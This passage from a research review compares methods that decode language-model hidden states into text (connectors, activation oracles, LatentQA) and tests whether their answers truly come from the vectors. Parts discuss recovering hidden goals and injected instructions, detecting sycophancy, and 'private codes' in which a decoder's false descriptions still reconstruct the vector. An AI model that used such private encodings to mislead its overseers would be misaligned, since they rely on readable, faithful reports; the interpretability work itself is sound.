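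The target model can be much larger than the decoder. Qwen3-4B read four foreign models with full training and scored highest on the largest, Yi-1.5-34B, at 0.299. Size isn't the only factor, since Qwen3-4B scored higher on Llama-3.1-8B (0.274) than on the larger Gemma-3-12B (0.269).

### Does a model read itself best?

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that a model trained to explain its own internal computations can do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. They call this the *privileged access hypothesis*. In their main test, they trained several decoders to describe sparse autoencoder (SAE) features of Llama-3.1-8B, inserting each feature's vector at the decoder's embedding layer. Decoders from the 8-billion-parameter Llama models received the vector directly. The others received it through a trained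 matrix, with a separate matrix for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

A judge model scored the descriptions of new features against existing labels. The researchers also tested the decoders on ordinary hidden states, which were absent from the training data, and scored those descriptions by how well another model could use them to predict which tokens the vector responds to. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

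| Decoder | Starting point of the matrix | SAE features | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | no matrix | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | no matrix | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no matrix | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | random | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | random | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | fitted to paired text | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| None: copy the label of the most similar training feature | – | 58.5 | 38.9 |

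The target model clearly beats Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, especially on hidden states, but Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, does just as well as the target. A decoder apparently doesn't have to be the target model itself if its directions are similar enough to the target's. Li and colleagues suggest that this similarity predicts performance.

The matrix accounts for much of the rest. Fitting it to paired text beforehand nearly tripled the large Llama's score on hidden states. Without this step, the large Llama had an additional handicap, because LoRA training could change the matrix only by a low-rank correction and left it mostly random. On hidden states, Qwen did worse than copying the label of the nearest feature, which suggests its matrix had learned to translate little besides SAE features.

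The target model also needed less training data. With 1,024 features per layer, it reached 71% of its final judge score, compared with 35% for Qwen. This is unsurprising because only Qwen needed a learned matrix. Gradient descent changes a matrix only along the directions of its training inputs, and 1,024 vectors span at most 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions, so Qwen's matrix was still random in at least three quarters of them.

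Another of their experiments used no vectors, so it needed no translation. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the trained models had to predict what Qwen would answer without the hint. A trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time and a trained Llama-3.1-8B 58.1%. This fits the hypothesis, but the copy may have done better because it knows and doesn't know the same things as the original. It can work out what it would answer itself, while Llama has to learn from examples what Qwen doesn't know.

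Evidence from similar tests of behaviour is mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how each of them would behave if a prompt were changed. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites a finding by Song and colleagues that models predicted their own sampling temperature (the setting for how random their output is) no better than that of other models. Neither result comes from reading hidden states, so both are only indirect evidence about which decoder to choose.

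Studies in which both decoders have a connector find much smaller differences. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports a ROUGE-L score of 0.286 for self-decoding and 0.274 for Qwen3-4B, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.002 to 0.022. However, Qwen3-4B has half as many parameters as Llama, and the larger Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B scored 0.283 and 0.296, the latter ahead of self-decoding. (These figures come from the paper's table, but its text describes the 8-billion-parameter decoder as worse than the 4-billion one on every measure of answer quality.) With Gemma-3-4B as the target, which is about the same size as Qwen3-4B, self-decoding scored higher on one of the two measures of answer quality and Qwen3-4B on the other, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

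The type of question matters more than the overall score suggests. On facts, Llama scored 0.295 when it read its own hidden states and 0.265 when Qwen3-4B read them. Qwen was slightly ahead on classification and summaries. This may be because a rough translation between the models preserves a topic or mood more easily than a date or nationality.

Zhao and colleagues also found little difference when decoders reconstructed 16-token texts. Llama-3.2-3B recovered its own inputs with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.46, and Llama-3.1-8B recovered them with 0.45. These two models belong to the same family, so this is a weak test of reading a foreign model. Their results for Mistral-7B come from real cross-decoding, though without self-decoding for comparison:

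| Decoder for Mistral-7B, layer 10 | ROUGE-1 | Names kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.51 | 0.74 |

They conclude that the decoder's family matters more than its size, although the Qwen decoders were also trained with different settings. Llama-3.1-8B's best score on its own vectors was 0.48. It did better on Mistral's vectors and better still on Gemma-7B's, at 0.64. This may be because those models keep more of the wording in the last token's vector, so the scores don't show that Llama is better at decoding other models' vectors in general.

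Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same width, so the connector's skip path passes Mistral's vector to Llama unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B did as well as Llama-3.2-3B, whose different width requires a trained matrix in the skip path, even though the directions in Mistral's vector should mean little in Llama-3.1-8B's hidden space. The MLP can evidently translate between the two models even when the skip path doesn't.

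The results of Li and colleagues differ from those of the other two studies largely because the studies train and test the two decoders differently. In Li and colleagues' main test, the target model reads its own vectors directly, while Qwen has to learn a translation for every layer from SAE features alone and then apply it to hidden states. In the other two studies, self-decoding also goes through a connector. Both connectors read a single layer, are trained on hundreds of thousands of hidden states, and are tested on the same kind of vector. A model's advantage in reading its own vectors is therefore most useful when labelled vectors are scarce or the test vectors differ from the training ones. When there is plenty of text for training a connector, a different model of similar size performs almost as well, except perhaps on precise facts.

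## Comparisons of the two methods on the same task

Scores from separate papers can't show whether a connector works better than raw injection, because the papers use different models, questions and scoring. Four studies from 2026 ran both methods on the same test. All four come from groups whose own system has a connector, and each group trained the raw-vector decoders for the comparison itself. Researchers usually tune their own system more carefully than the baselines, so small leads for the connector deserve some suspicion.

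### A trained map against trained weights

Pepper and colleagues report the most closely matched comparison, though only in a few sentences. They trained activation oracles with rank-4 LoRA on the same vectors and labels as their connectors, and scored both the same way.

| Test | Connector, frozen decoder | Rank-4 LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Right topic first | 82.9% (full matrix) | 81.6% |
| Hit rate on Goodfire SAE features | 59.2% (scale and bias) | 62.3% |

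Each figure has a standard error of 0.6 points. The gap on topics could be chance, while the gap on SAE features probably isn't.

The two rows use different connectors. On topics, the connector was a full matrix with 16.8 million parameters. That is more than the rank-4 LoRA weights, which have about 10.5 million if they cover every linear layer, as in Karvonen and colleagues' oracles. The result on SAE features is more impressive, because a connector with 4,097 parameters came within about three points of LoRA weights more than 2,000 times its size.

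This comparison is close to a direct test of whether to train the map or the decoder, but the two methods may also inject the vector differently. An activation oracle normally adds the vector after the second block, whereas the connector's output replaces an embedding. The SAE test also takes the best of six descriptions, which the connector produces by varying the vector's length. If the oracle used norm matching, varying the length would change nothing, and the oracle would have gained less from its six attempts.

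The comparison doesn't test how well each method reads kinds of vectors that were absent from training, the task on which small connectors looked best. These results don't show whether a LoRA oracle trained on topics could describe SAE features. Pepper and colleagues suggest that connectors and decoder training could be combined, but they didn't try it.

### Answering questions from one vector

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* compares its connector, trained together with LoRA weights, to retrained versions of LatentQA and Activation Oracles and to two untrained methods. Each system reads one vector from a text of at most 64 tokens. In the results below, the decoder is always a copy of the target model, and the ROUGE-L scores are for all 1,500 questions and for the 700 factual ones.

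| Method | Qwen3-4B, all | Qwen3-4B, facts | Llama-3.1-8B, all | Llama-3.1-8B, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector and LoRA | 0.254 | 0.233 | 0.286 | 0.295 |
| LatentQA | 0.235 | 0.200 | 0.285 | 0.280 |
| Activation Oracles | 0.198 | 0.129 | 0.273 | 0.263 |
| SelfIE | 0.064 | 0.019 | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Patchscopes | 0.065 | 0.018 | 0.071 | 0.017 |

On Qwen, the 95% confidence interval for the connector's lead is 0.045 to 0.066 over the oracles and 0.009 to 0.028 over LatentQA. These intervals come from resampling the test questions, so they don't cover variation between training runs. The paper gives no intervals for Llama, where the connector leads LatentQA by only 0.001. On that model, LatentQA was slightly ahead on classification and summaries, and the connector was ahead on facts.

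On Qwen, too, scores on facts account for most of the connector's lead, about four-fifths of it over LatentQA and nearly nine-tenths over the oracles. But the oracles score twice as high on facts on Llama as on Qwen, a much larger difference than for the other trained systems, so the oracle run on Qwen may have gone badly.

Two judge models also scored the Qwen connector system's answers, though not the other systems'. On 50 fact questions, 64–70% of its answers scored at least 3 out of 5 for topic, but only 24–30% did for factual detail, so even the best system in the table still gets most details wrong.

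ROUGE-L underrates the untrained methods because only the trained decoders had learned to answer briefly. If the reference answer is "France", a decoder that writes a full sentence about France scores poorly. A judge that checks for the right information is fairer to the untrained methods.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* uses such a judge, Qwen3-32B, to score answers against the source text. The researchers retrained or reran all five methods on their own data, using one vector from the last token of each text. The test has 1,560 texts, each with one question about its gist and one about a detail. The table gives the average score on a scale from 0 to 1. Every decoder is again a copy of the target model.

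| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| SelfIE | 0.120 | 0.044 |
| Activation Oracles | 0.423 | 0.496 |
| LatentQA | 0.475 | 0.516 |
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | 0.492 | – |
| Text reconstruction through a connector | 0.458 | 0.473 |
| The same, after one round of preference training | 0.511 | 0.523 |
| The same, after four rounds | 0.608 | 0.587 |

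The untrained methods do badly here too, so phrasing alone doesn't explain their low scores. However, the researchers changed both methods to answer questions directly. They removed SelfIE's request for a summary and Patchscopes' list of examples, which shows the decoder what kind of answer to give. The scores therefore provide little evidence of how well the original prompts work for tasks such as identifying a person.

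Among the systems trained to answer questions on Llama, the one with a connector leads LatentQA by 0.017, and LatentQA leads the oracles by 0.052. LatentQA and the oracles both inject a raw vector without a connector, but they do it in different ways. In this test, the choice between those two ways made about three times as much difference as adding a connector to the better one.

### Comparing the raw methods with each other

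The retrained LatentQA and Activation Oracles in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* are similar enough for a useful comparison. Both use rank-64 LoRA, the same 331,520 questions and the same batch size, but their learning rates and schedules differ. LatentQA replaces the placeholder's vector at the first block, while the oracles add a norm-matched vector at the second. LatentQA scored higher for both target models, as it did in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*.

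That is some evidence for replacement, which Karvonen and colleagues gave up because the decoder's vectors grew out of control.

The order reverses in the study by Gressel and colleagues, where the oracles recovered 53.6% of instructions and LatentQA 44.2%. Each method in that study was trained on its own published data where available, and the oracles' data are far larger and more varied. Much of the oracles' usual advantage seems to come from that training mixture, which the two question-answering studies didn't fully reproduce.

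As adapted in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, SelfIE and Patchscopes insert a raw vector at the same block and use the same question, but SelfIE fills five placeholders and Patchscopes fills one. On Llama, SelfIE scored 0.120 and Patchscopes scored 0.027. Repetition may help an untrained decoder detect the vector, although each method also used its own best source layer. In the other study, where SelfIE inserted its copies two layers higher than Patchscopes did, five copies brought no improvement.

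### What preference training adds

The highest scores in the judge-based table come from preference training, so they aren't evidence that connectors work better. The reconstruction system already had its connector before that training, and it scored below LatentQA. After one round of training it scored slightly higher than every other system, and after four rounds it scored much higher. No raw-vector decoder in the comparison received similar training.

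The pipeline also has the advantage of using Qwen3-32B, which supplied the rewards and the scores, to answer the questions from the reconstruction. The other systems answer with the decoder itself, which on Llama has a quarter as many parameters as Qwen3-32B.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* compares several rewards on Qwen3-4B, each for one round:

| Reward | Gist | Detail | Overlap in names and numbers |
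|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 |
| Gist only | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 |
| Detail only | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.219 |
| Overlap only | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 |
| All three, as in the main system | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 |

Rewarding gist alone gave the best scores for both gist and detail but reduced the overlap in exact names and numbers. The judge evidently scores reconstructions higher when they are right in substance, even if they lose some of the original wording. With a reward based on BERTScore, the judge's scores fell very slightly.

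The average gain was consistent across training runs. With five random seeds, one round of preference training raised the gist score by 0.089 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.010. But on Wikipedia texts, one round made the Llama decoder worse at details. About 13% of its outputs on those texts became repetitive, which explains roughly 70% of the decline.

A different judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the answers about intent, harm category, complaints and findings in a test on unfamiliar texts. The test used 250 harmful requests and 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, with fixed rules to check names. All systems read Llama-3.1-8B:

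| Method | Intent of request | Category of harm | Patient's complaint | Another finding | Invented a name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracles | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 99% |
| LatentQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 90% |
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 87% |
| Reconstruction, before preference training | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 6% |
| Reconstruction, after four rounds | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 10% |

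The three question-answering systems do not rank in a consistent order. The system with a connector did best on intent and worst on the patient's complaint. The reconstruction system was far ahead on the category of harm even before preference training, perhaps because the large model that reads its output is well suited to choosing from a list of ten categories.

It also invented far fewer names, but it rarely found the right one, and no system identified more than 9% of the patients. The question-answering systems had learned to answer every question, while a reconstruction can leave the name out.

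### Listing instructions from a sequence

Only Gressel and colleagues compare the two methods on a sequence of vectors. Every system reads Qwen3.5-9B's layer-16 vectors for the last 128 response tokens, and its output should cover all the instructions in the prompt. The table shows coverage for four kinds of prompts.

| Method | Ordinary requests | Roles and formats | Hidden goals | Injected instructions | Average |
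|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 0.767 | 0.311 | 0.366 | 0.325 | 0.442 |
| Activation Oracles | 0.898 | 0.398 | 0.417 | 0.429 | 0.536 |
| Linear connector and LoRA | 0.971 | 0.661 | 0.599 | 0.531 | 0.691 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 0.977 | 0.761 | 0.646 | 0.685 | 0.767 |

The baselines had no reinforcement learning, so the fair comparison is with the connector system before reinforcement learning. At that stage, it leads the oracles by 0.155. The lead is 0.186 under GPT-5.5, a second judge that played no part in training, so the result doesn't depend on a single judge.

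The difference in training is probably the main reason for the gap. The connector system was trained on about 280,000 lists of instructions, while the baseline oracles were trained mostly to answer questions. The oracles tended to summarize the prompt in one sentence that covered one or two instructions. That is nearly enough for an ordinary request with a single task, where they trailed by only 0.073, but they trailed by 0.263 on prompts with many rules about role and format. A lack of training in listing instructions would produce this pattern, but it isn't obvious that a missing connector would.

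Longer lists also risk more false entries. Hallucination was 0.037 for the connector system before reinforcement learning and 0.006 for the oracles.

The lead was smaller on two public benchmarks of harmful and deceptive prompts, which the target model nearly always refused. Coverage averaged 0.458 for the connector system before reinforcement learning and 0.381 for the oracles. The connector system also did better on two other target models, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-3-8B, but only after reinforcement learning, so these results don't help to separate the causes.

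### What else differed

The next table lists the main differences besides the connector. The papers don't always give parameter counts, so some counts in the table follow from the stated dimensions.

| Study | Training data | Trained parameters, connector system | Trained parameters, raw-vector decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper and colleagues | the same | 16.8M or 4,097 | about 10.5M |
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, on Qwen | connector first reconstructs 469,000 texts | about 243M | 132M |
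| *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, question answering on Llama | connector first reconstructs 166,000 texts | about 579M | about 168M |
| Gressel and colleagues | instruction lists against published data | 16.8M plus rank-32 LoRA | LoRA only |

The most serious problem in the two question-answering studies is the reconstruction stage, which teaches the system what a vector contains before it sees any questions. Karvonen and colleagues' context prediction serves much the same purpose for raw-vector decoders, but the oracles in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* trained only on questions. The 0.017 lead over LatentQA could easily come from the extra stage.

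Other differences favour the raw-vector decoders. Their LoRA weights had rank 64, while the connector systems in the second and third rows used rank 16. In the third row, the researchers tried six source layers for LatentQA and the oracles and kept the best, but tested the question-answering connector only on Llama's last layer. Layer choice matters particularly for the oracles, which did best with vectors from the middle of the model and worse with those from the end. It is hard to tell which method the differences favour overall.

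The LatentQA runs in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* raise a further doubt because their learning-rate schedule advanced once per epoch instead of once per training step, which left the rate almost constant. The researchers also no longer had the exact launch settings, which they say need checking against archived records.

Pan and colleagues designed LatentQA for whole sequences, so testing it with one vector changes the task. Retraining it on single vectors removes the problem of unfamiliar input, but doesn't show how the methods would compare if each received all the vectors from a prompt.

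The two question-answering studies also don't independently confirm each other, because they share several authors and the later one reuses the earlier one's connector and many of its text sources.

### The missing experiment

None of these four studies compares raw vectors with a connector using a trained decoder and holding everything else fixed. Pepper and colleagues varied only the connector, using a series of maps from the identity to a full matrix, but they tested it only with a frozen decoder and one vector. The connector clearly matters there, because a frozen decoder has no other way to adapt. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* varies the connector with a trained decoder, but its series has no raw-vector version, and several other settings change along with the connector.

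| Decoder | One vector | Sequence of vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | raw vector to full matrix, by Pepper and colleagues | not in these studies |
| Trained with LoRA | several connectors but no raw vector, in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | not in these studies |

A full test would need at least twelve runs, with at least three kinds of connector in each cell of this grid: a fixed scale, a scale with a bias and a low-rank term, and a Q-Former. All runs would use the same target model, source layer, injection point and training questions, and either all or none would start with reconstruction. The learning rate would need separate tuning in each run, because a setting that suits a large connector may not suit LoRA weights. In the sequence runs, the connector should treat each vector separately, so that the runs don't also differ in whether vectors are merged.

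The most important comparison is within the bottom row. LoRA can do part of what a connector does, so the connector should help a trained decoder less than a frozen one. If the scores in that row were nearly equal, the connector would be worth having only for cross-decoding or for keeping the model frozen.

The compute required wouldn't be prohibitive. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, training a raw-vector decoder for Llama took 15 to 24 GPU-hours. Twelve runs of that size would take 180 to 290 GPU-hours, at most a tenth of the roughly 2,900 used for the whole study. Sequences and repeated seeds would add to the total.

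### What the methods cost

GPU-hours are hard to compare between papers that use different hardware. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* provides the best figures because all its training ran on A100s. Its figures are for one source layer.

| System | Llama-3.1-8B as decoder | Mistral-Small-24B as decoder |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 15 | 35 |
| Activation Oracles | 24 | 97 |
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, both stages | 23 | – |
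| Reconstruction, supervised | 12 | 28 |
| Each round of preference training | about 15 | about 31 |

The last row adds up the GPU-hours for the steps of a round, assuming the paper lists them per round, as its totals suggest. On that assumption, the best Llama system took about 70 GPU-hours, nearly five times as many as LatentQA.

The injection formula takes almost no compute, so the difference between LatentQA and the oracles must come from how long and how efficiently each one trained. The connector's two training stages took about as long as training one oracle, so adding a connector doesn't have to make training slow.

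Training small connectors takes little compute, even for large models. For models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, Pepper and colleagues needed four to six hours on one A100. For models of 70 to 72 billion parameters, they report 9 to 15 hours on three GPUs, or 27 to 45 GPU-hours, although the paper's discussion gives about 10. Karvonen and colleagues needed 90 GPU-hours on newer hardware for their 70-billion-parameter oracle. Gressel and colleagues used 27 GPU-hours for supervised training, including collecting the hidden states, and another 38 for reinforcement learning.

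Training memory depends partly on the number of trained parameters. With the usual optimiser, each parameter requires four 32-bit numbers (its value, its gradient and two running averages), or 16 bytes. That comes to about 66 kilobytes for a scale and a bias, 2.7 gigabytes for rank-64 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, and 8.6 gigabytes for the Q-Former that fits the same model. Freezing the decoder does not remove the memory needed for backpropagation through it, because gradients must still pass back through every decoder layer to reach the connector.

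At inference, cross-decoding requires a second model, while self-decoding needs only one copy of the large model's weights because the program can switch the LoRA corrections on and off. A small connector with a frozen decoder doesn't need that switch, so the same running model can serve users and describe its own vectors.

The difference is bigger for studies of many layers. With Qwen3-4B as the decoder, a separate Q-Former for each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would add up to 7.7 billion parameters, almost as many as Llama has, but a single activation oracle or a single scale and bias can read several layers.

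A question-answering decoder has to run again for each new question about a vector. The reconstruction system decodes the vector once, and any language model can then answer questions from the resulting text. But if the text omits a detail, the model can't retrieve it from the text to answer later questions.

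## Whether the answer comes from the vector

A decoder can write a fluent answer even when the vector contributes nothing. The decoder is a language model with its own knowledge, and training teaches it, or its connector, which answers are common. If a researcher asks for the favourite food of someone called Maria Silva, the decoder can reasonably guess "pizza" without using the vector.

In text inversion, the answer depends on the vector only through the recovered input text, which the researcher usually already has. This is hardest to detect in self-decoding, where the decoder is a copy of the target model. After recovering the input, the copy can repeat whatever the target did with it, so its answer looks exactly like one read directly from the vector. A good test therefore needs something in the target that the decoder can't work out from the text.

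### Tests that a text reader can pass

Many early tests lacked a comparison with a model that answers without the vector. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) repeated a standard test that asks for facts such as a country's currency, and compared LatentQA and Patchscopes with a text baseline, in which the same model answers from the input text alone. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LatentQA and the text baseline both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model, the text baseline averaged 68%, LatentQA 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

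A follow-up experiment used text inversion deliberately. One model reconstructed the input from Llama's layer-15 vectors, and another answered the questions from the reconstruction. The answers were right about 64% of the time, as LatentQA's were. Inversion could therefore account for LatentQA's whole score, but the test can't show whether LatentQA works that way.

### PersonaQA

To separate them, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a test about invented people. They fine-tuned a target model on biographies and interviews until it had learned each person's country and favourite food, drink, sport, music and board game. The decoder had no such training. It received vectors from a text that named the person without giving the answer, so recovering the text would not be enough to answer the question.

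In the first version of the test, the answers fit the names, so a decoder can guess a country from a surname. LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for a model that saw only the text. When the second version shuffled the answers among the people, LatentQA's accuracy fell to between 0 and 8%, depending on the attribute. Its answers also matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, which is good evidence that it was guessing from the names.

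In the third version, the answers themselves are invented, and LatentQA and Patchscopes both scored zero. These scores are weaker evidence against the two methods than they appear, because the decoder would have had to produce made-up words it had never seen.

Li and colleagues next taught the decoder the facts as well, using 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. The table gives averages over the six attributes. Its first row comes from the earlier version, which had more possible answers.

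| Which model knows the facts | LatentQA | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0% | 0% |
| Target and decoder | 24% | 35% |
| Decoder only | 27% | 37% |

The decoders did no better when the target had learned the facts than when it hadn't. Apparently they got at most the person's name from the vector and filled in the rest from their own training. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful decoder would score zero in the last row. But a decoder that has learned the list of ten answers would be right at least 10% of the time by guessing well, and Patchscopes had an attempt at every target layer. A run with another person's vector would have shown how much of the 27% came from guessing.

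Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled version with 100 people and gave their oracles the vectors from "My name is" followed by a person's name. On this test, the open-weight oracles scored about 14% and untrained decoders about 5%. Guessing probably doesn't explain the 14%. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared an answer, so always giving that answer would be right 3 to 5% of the time.

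The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. It scored about the same with each training mixture, so the larger mixture can't explain this result. Besides the training differences mentioned earlier, the researchers suggest that Claude may have absorbed the facts differently.

Nobody knows what a perfect decoder would score on this test. The shuffled data have too few examples of each answer to train a linear probe, and on the 200-person version a probe averaged only 25%. The fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people but were close to chance on yes/no versions, so their recall of the facts was unreliable. A model processing "My name is Maria Silva" also probably won't retrieve her favourite board game, and a fact that isn't retrieved from the weights won't be in the vector. The steering-vector oracle described earlier did better when its author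 primed the target model first, which fits this explanation.

### Released oracles on harder questions

PersonaQA and the secret-word tasks use models with facts or habits deliberately trained into them. A 2026 post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes tests of the released Qwen3 oracles on more ordinary behaviour, mostly the reasoning of the 32-billion-parameter model.

Vagueness was the most common problem. When the researchers asked the oracle what the model was unsure about or what information it lacked, a judge model classed 49.4% of 77 answers as vague or generic. Uncertainty about "its calculations", for example, would be a correct answer for most maths problems. Specific answers were often invented. For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle said the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

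Three of the tests were designed so that nearby text wouldn't help. In the first, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. The oracle kept outputting 10 or 12, whatever the problem. For long expressions, the model may not have computed the answer yet, so there may have been no answer to decode, but the oracle also failed on 1 + 1.

The second test was whether the oracle could detect when a user's stated preference had swayed the model's answer. The oracle's best AUC (the chance that a swayed example scores higher than an unswayed one) was 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe reached 0.77, but it was scored on its own training data, and the test had only 20 examples. Bauer and colleagues got a much clearer signal in their flattery test by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so the researchers' scoring method may have hidden some of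 the information the oracle extracted.

The third test has the best design. The model worked on a puzzle whose prompt was either complete or missing a key fact, and the oracle read neutral phrases such as "That means we only need to".

| Puzzle prompt | Phrase | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | the model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | the model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | copied from the complete case | 57% |

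The first and last rows have identical tokens in different contexts, and the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases, so it evidently relied on the phrase itself. But the missing fact may have left no trace at those tokens, and the post doesn't report a probe on these vectors that would rule this out.

The researchers also asked the oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after they removed cases that a text reader could solve. They edited the earlier reasoning in 15 examples so that the model would backtrack for a different reason, while keeping the tokens at the point of reading the same. The oracle's answer changed correctly in eight cases, and in all eight it repeated a keyword from just before that point. The oracle received no text, so the vectors must have carried the keyword, but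 a person could have read it in the text.

Some results were better. The oracle scored an F1 of 0.45 at recovering the tokens before a passage, compared with 0.20 for a language model that saw the passage as text. It also detected a "pirate" steering vector too weak to visibly change the target's writing. The post suggests that narrow fine-tuning may act much like adding a constant vector. If so, the secret-keeping models on which oracles do well could be unusually easy to read.

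In a final test, the researchers asked about topics that Chinese models are trained to avoid, such as the Tiananmen protests. The oracle revealed censored facts at least as readily without a vector as with one. It is a fine-tuned Qwen model reading another Qwen model, so the facts were already in its weights, and its training had apparently weakened the censorship. A paper on the same experiments, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation include a run without vectors and tasks that text inversion can't solve.

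### Removing, swapping and blocking

If an oracle that uses norm-matched addition is run without vectors, its accuracy could fall just because it was not trained with a bare question mark at the placeholder. Giving it a vector from a different text avoids this problem. Suppose a decoder classifies film reviews with 90% accuracy, which falls to 60% when the vectors are swapped between reviews. Then 30 points of accuracy depend on having the right vector. If a model that reads the reviews scores 92%, those 30 points are not evidence that the vectors contain anything beyond what is in the text.

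*Universal Activation Verbalizer* tests the tuned LoRA weights without the connector's output, and they did well on classification-style questions but poorly on factual ones. Feeding the untuned decoder the output of a random connector didn't help, so extra soft tokens are useless unless they carry something the decoder can read. Swapping connector outputs between texts in the complete system would also have been useful.

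Zhao and colleagues broke the link between vector and text during training instead. They trained three connectors with a frozen decoder, each to produce a different kind of text from the same kind of vector:

| Text the connector had to produce | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| The vector's own source text | 0.474 | 0.782 |
| The same words in reverse order | 0.410 | 0.738 |
| An unrelated text | 0.076 | 0.396 |

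The last row shows the score the system can reach from its knowledge of Wikipedia prose alone. The first row's score is far higher, so the reconstructions clearly depend on the vectors. The second row is further evidence of this, because reversed text is unnatural for a language model to write. The last row also shows a weakness of the metric, since text with no connection to the vector still gets a BERTScore of about 0.4.

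This control can show that a passage as a whole depends on the vector, but not that any single detail does. For example, when the decoder replaced the name Rob James with Mark Jones, it got the form of the page from the vector but presumably supplied the wrong name itself.

Gressel and colleagues asked which part of the text their decoder gets its information from. The decoder uses vectors taken from the target model's response to list the instructions in the prompt. The response text often reveals those instructions, but the vectors can also carry information from the prompt through attention. To separate these two sources, they kept each response fixed and ran it through the target model again while preventing its tokens from attending to the prompt. In another run, they replaced the user's prompt with a neutral placeholder. The table shows the share of instructions recovered.

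| Source | Ordinary requests | Roles and formats | Hidden goals | Injected instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors, normal run | 0.977 | 0.761 | 0.646 | 0.685 | 0.767 |
| Vectors, attention to prompt blocked | 0.930 | 0.481 | 0.328 | 0.412 | 0.538 |
| Vectors, user's prompt replaced | 0.834 | 0.322 | 0.227 | 0.387 | 0.443 |
| Response text only, read by GPT-5.5 | 0.919 | 0.444 | 0.461 | 0.536 | 0.590 |

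Coverage stays at about 70% of its normal level when the response can't draw on the prompt. GPT-5.5 recovers slightly more than that from the words of the response alone. The vectors matter most for instructions that the response doesn't reveal. The decoder found 76.0% of the hidden goals and injected instructions themselves, while GPT-5.5 found 54.6%.

Gressel and colleagues treat the blocked and replaced runs as robustness tests, because in both the decoder receives vectors unlike those it was trained on. The true split between prompt and response is therefore uncertain.

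Even the extra coverage is a form of text inversion, because the correct answers are instructions written in the prompt. The decoder can also list instructions that the model isn't following. On a benchmark of 1,500 harmful prompts, the target model never complied, yet the decoder recovered 61.5% of the adversarial instructions.

### What reconstruction checks

A natural language autoencoder reconstructs the vector from the description, which makes it hard for the description to be entirely unrelated to the vector, but individual statements in it can still be false.

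Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured the gap on a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. Its reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and rebuilt the vector. If r is the reconstruction score, the claim's contribution is

Δr = r(original description) − r(description with the claim changed)

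Only about 2% of 1,517 claims made a noticeable difference. But the test detected a topic known to be in the vector only 28% of the time, and if it misses other claims at the same rate, the true figure is closer to 8%. Paraphrasing a description hardly changed its score, while masking its content words lowered it sharply, so the score seems to depend mainly on the general subject.

The reconstruction can also depend on a false claim. Suppose a vector comes from a story about a blue door. The decoder writes "red door", and the reconstructor has learned to turn "red" into the vector for blue. The reconstruction is then perfect even though the description is wrong. Dingeto calls this a *private code*, and found such codes in all five standard training runs on small models that read template-based texts, where the true content of every vector was known. The codes appeared even though those runs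 started from fluent, accurate descriptions.

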